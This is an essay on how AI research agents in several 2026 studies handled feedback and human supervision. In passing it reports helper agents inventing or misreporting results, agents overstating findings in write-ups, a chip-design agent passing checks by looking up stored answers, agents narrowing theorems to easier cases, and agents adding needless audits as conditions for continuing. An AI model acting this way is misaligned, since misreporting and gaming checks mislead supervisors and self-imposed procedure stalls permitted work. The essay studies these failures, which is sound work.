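Many of the early tests used small datasets that the agents had written or chosen by hand. A failure on a weak test is little reason to drop an idea. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a 30 per cent chance of being true, and a false hypothesis passes the test 5 per cent of the time. A failure should lower the agent's confidence to 21 per cent if the test detects a real effect only 40 per cent of the time, and to 4 per cent if it detects one 90 per cent of the time. The agents treated failures on weak tests as if the tests were strong. They also began with their most ambitious ideas, so rejecting ideas too quickly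 left them with the least interesting ones.

But some of the rejections were probably correct. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the alarm agent tried don't work either. The agent's larger mistake was to stop looking for other signals.

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents settle too early in pilot runs, so they barred the agents from writing a paper for the first 48 hours unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still settled too early, and not for lack of resources, since both finished with more than half of their API credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

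### Reviews the agents could not use

The agents had plenty of feedback. They could request reviews from another agent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers considered most serious.

| Human reviewer's criticism | Reviewing agent's criticism |
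|---|---|
| The five personality traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits are "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case" |
| A few failed signals can't show that no signal would work | Failure of six statistics "does not establish no advantage" |
| The measure of personality may be circular | "how does a fixed lexicon measure verbosity rather than topic?" |
| The writing obscures what the agent did and found | The paper has "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |

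The agents responded by narrowing their claims, adding caveats and running further experiments, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noticed that whenever the agent gave up a hypothesis, the replacement was narrower and duller.

Kirgis and colleagues think the agents failed to prioritize. The reviews listed fatal faults next to many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Suppose a review lists ten faults and one is fatal. A researcher who fixes three at random has a 30 per cent chance of fixing the fatal one. The chance is lower if they start with the easiest faults, because adding a caveat takes minutes, while fixing the fatal fault may mean replacing a dataset, which can take days.

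The verdicts were also too mild. The reviewing agent mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, which could suggest that a few more revisions would be enough. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

More reviews of the same kind would therefore probably not have helped much. A supervisor could have added the missing ranking in one sentence, such as "Nothing else matters until you replace the hand-picked traits." Nobody tried this, so we don't know whether it would have worked. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became fixed on their first approach. If an agent has no better idea, telling it which fault is fatal may only make it give up sooner.

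The agreement between human and AI reviewers is weak evidence that AI reviews can guide research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing this would require some good papers too.

An agent can also correctly criticize its own work and then ignore the criticism. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. Near the end, the agent made five narrow changes to its latest successful design, and all five failed. Its notes from this period include the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it kept proposing small changes to the same design.

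### How far to trust the two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. A reviewer who hadn't written the original paper might not have minded. But the reviewing agent had never seen the original papers and still raised many of the same objections, so the reviewers' preferences can't explain all of the criticism.

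The task may have encouraged negative results, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed. The agents also had far less time than the original authors, and no human researcher attempted the questions under the same limits. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon undergo runaway self-improvement, which could have affected how they read the logs. They released the reviews so others could check them, but they released detailed logs for only one of the two projects, because the original paper for the other was not yet public.

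They repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, to see whether their set-up was at fault. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began testing a solution at scale, and had a few hundred dollars left for the paper. It did find real data of the kind the question required, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But it also ended with a negative result and no new contribution. The failure was not limited to one model or piece of software, though Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, might have done better. They could not test it because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

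The agents' results were weak, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Supervisors can't count on accurate reporting, though. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

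### Feedback that agents acted on

Agents in some other projects used criticism much better. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spent about two weeks studying copper-zinc alloys, which matter for making methanol. It investigated how molecules that stick to the surface change which metal gathers there.

The system's draft mainly claimed that a molecule called formate draws zinc to one type of crystal surface and drives it away from another. An AI auditor pointed out that formate also covered the two surfaces at different densities. The system ran new calculations at matching densities and found that sparse formate drew zinc to both surfaces. Formate drove zinc away from the second surface only at higher density, so the original explanation was wrong.

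This criticism named one alternative explanation and implied a calculation that could test it. The auditor could also block a claim or order more work, while the reviewers in the shadow evaluations could only comment. Either difference might explain why the system acted on the criticism, but the field, models and software also differed.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that obligation matters. In the study, agents chose training data for a model that answers questions about images, and got a score after each attempt. Given only the task description, they matched published methods within ten attempts, but mostly by adjusting what they already had. In one typical session, eight of ten attempts stayed with a type of strategy the agent had already used.

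Giving agents a list of strategies or access to research papers did not change this, but requiring them to cite, implement and adapt a published method at every attempt did. Under the strictest version of this rule, an agent combined two ideas into a method that beat published ones while using a tenth as much data. This problem had a score and a large literature, so the rule may work less well where nobody has published a good method to adapt. Still, the result suggests that agents can have good advice and not use it until the task requires them to.

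Supervisors can also rule out easy responses to criticism. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight trials in which one professor and seven students had agents develop algorithms for chip-design software. The agents were not allowed to solve an easier version of a problem and call it finished unless someone explicitly decided to change the question. In one trial, a counterexample refuted the agents' proposed guarantee for a way of connecting points on a chip. The agents found a working construction 53 minutes later. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have just listed such a counterexample as another limitation.

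### What people contributed

Several groups recorded every time a person stepped in. The longest list is in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well interpretability tools help predict a model's decisions. In one part of the project, an agent spent 25.5 hours trying to improve these predictions and produced 78 variants.

The table sorts the inputs from four studies into five types. The sorting is a reconstruction, and some inputs fit more than one type. Only some of the studies count the opening instructions as an input.

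| Type of input | Kirgis and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Safdar and Saadeldin | Fei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: what counts as success, and within what limits | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Direction: what kind of idea to pursue | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Persistence: whether to carry on or stop | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Procedure: set-up, permissions, records and presentation | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
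| Repair: fixing software or technical errors | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 22 | 9 | 16 |

Unlike the others, most of the nine direction inputs in the alloy project came when the system reached a decision point and prompted a person to approve its proposal or choose what to do. A person who approves a good proposal may have contributed a lot of judgment or almost none, and the count doesn't show which.

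Repairs and rules seem to have had lasting effects in that project. Whenever a person corrected a technical problem, the system saved the correction as a reusable instruction. Fei and colleagues report that none of the four problems came back. Technical corrections are easier to save than taste, because the system can recognize when the same fault recurs.

In the interpretability project, all three of the researchers' inputs on direction encouraged the agent to search more widely. After 21 experiments, small changes had stopped helping, and the researchers told it to "try more radical approaches". The agent then thought of generating simple candidate rules automatically, which produced the first variant to beat the best existing tool in the main development test. The researchers had contributed the judgment that small changes were no longer worth making, but no technical idea.

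Nearly the same advice failed later, when the researchers encouraged "ground-breaking ideas from first principle" after 49 experiments. The agent spent 4.5 hours, about 18 per cent of the run, on approaches that all made its results worse. The researchers also encouraged it to try a technique it had considered and given a low priority. The technique didn't help, so the agent's judgment was better than theirs in this case. Only one of the three inputs led to an improvement, though Zhong and colleagues could reasonably argue that ruling out the failed approaches was useful.

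The agent showed some good judgment without prompting. It noticed that its quick test could score the same code at 83.5 per cent on one run and 77.3 per cent on another, and switched to a slower, more reliable test. But its final accuracy was only one or two percentage points higher than the best existing tool's, a difference mostly within the margin of error.

Safdar and Saadeldin also intervened when progress had levelled off. Only 6 of 29 consecutive hypotheses had improved the network, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. They gave the agent access to research papers, allowed it to change the network's code, and required it to cite a source for each idea or state that it had none. The share of hypotheses that changed the code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and the network's best accuracy rose from 95.1 to 96.6 per cent.

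They conclude that an agent's productivity depends most on its tools and permissions. But they acknowledge that they changed several things at once, and permission to edit code could by itself explain much of the rise in code changes. The success rate rose only from 36 to 38 per cent.

They gave their most specific advice later, when they required bold ideas and listed five examples. The agent tried versions of all five. Only 2 of its next 18 hypotheses succeeded. Together they added 0.26 percentage points, though the larger gain came from one of the suggested directions. By then the agent was working on a harder set of images, so the small gain doesn't show that the advice was poor.

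The agent also tended to go back to small changes after a bold idea failed, even when it was free to try another bold one. Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of its caution on their own rules, which kept a change only if it improved the current best network. Such rules prevent an agent from combining two ideas that fail separately but might work together.

### Plateaus that might have ended anyway

A single log can show that progress resumed after a message, but not whether it would have resumed anyway or how often the same message would work. People usually step in when a project is going badly, and bad stretches often end on their own.

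The interpretability agent made about seven improvements in 78 variants, or one in eleven. If improvements came at random at that rate, any five variants would include at least one 38 per cent of the time, so an improvement soon after a nudge is weak evidence that the nudge worked. The evidence is somewhat stronger here because the new idea was clearly more radical than earlier ones, which is what the researchers had asked for.

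Noise makes it hard to tell even whether progress resumed. The image-recognition agent accepted a change that raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in a test set of 10,000. The same change could easily have failed on a second run, and the agent would then have built on a different network.

Comparing two runs helps little if several things changed between them. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that improved a model for ranking search suggestions. In an early campaign, the agents kept 10 of 64 changes, or 15.6 per cent. After the engineers redesigned the system, agents kept 325 of 1,097, or 29.6 per cent. The engineers had changed both the measure of success and the information the agents received, and they acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison.

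Many of the 325 changes may also have done nothing. The agents kept a change if it beat a repeat run of the existing model by a set margin. The engineers based this margin on the average difference between such repeats. If the margin equals the average gap between two identical runs and the gaps follow a normal distribution, a useless change would pass about 21 per cent of the time. But the final model raised the number of searches by 0.23 per cent in a test on real users, so at least some of the changes were real improvements.

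### Keeping the question intact

The most valuable human input at Meta may have been about the goal. The engineers found that their first measure of success gave too much credit for predicting obvious clicks, so improving it didn't reliably help users. Choosing better experiments would not have fixed that. The engineers also supplied ideas when progress stalled. In the early campaign, the agent tried eight changes to the training algorithm without success before the engineers directed it towards the design of the model. Li and colleagues give examples of these inputs but don't say how many there were.

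The final model made the search suggestions slower to appear. Even the improved measure did not include speed, so the agents had no reason to avoid this.

Protecting the goal was also important in the chip-design trials. When agents tried to make a theorem easier by restricting it to special cases, the researchers refused, and they didn't need to know how to prove the full version to do so. In another trial, an agent's program passed hundreds of checks by looking up good solutions stored in advance. The checks confirmed that each circuit worked, but not that the program could optimize a new one, and it failed on inputs that weren't in its store.

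Technical suggestions had a mixed record here too. One researcher's suggestion to process several options together led to a faster tool for rewriting circuits. In another trial, a suggestion to add more detailed electrical feedback didn't improve the results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their own advice was a hypothesis to test, which seems right, since suggestions also failed in the interpretability project.

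The researchers devoted noticeable attention to stopping unnecessary work. Agents kept auditing and documenting things they had already settled, and sometimes treated another audit as a condition for continuing. Of 16 interventions that the researchers selected from one project, four cut back this kind of procedure. Because the 16 were selected, a quarter is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem was. Still, these cases are a reason not to answer every failure with another compulsory check. The researchers found a check worthwhile when its result could change what the agent did next.

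The professor estimated from memory that supervision took only a few active hours a week, mostly spent asking questions, reading results and redirecting the work, much as a thesis supervisor does. Safdar and Saadeldin watched their agent for one or two hours a day during active periods but list only nine interventions. If they watched for 90 minutes on 50 days, that is about eight hours of watching for every recorded intervention. Counting a supervisor's messages may therefore greatly underestimate the attention needed to know when to send one.
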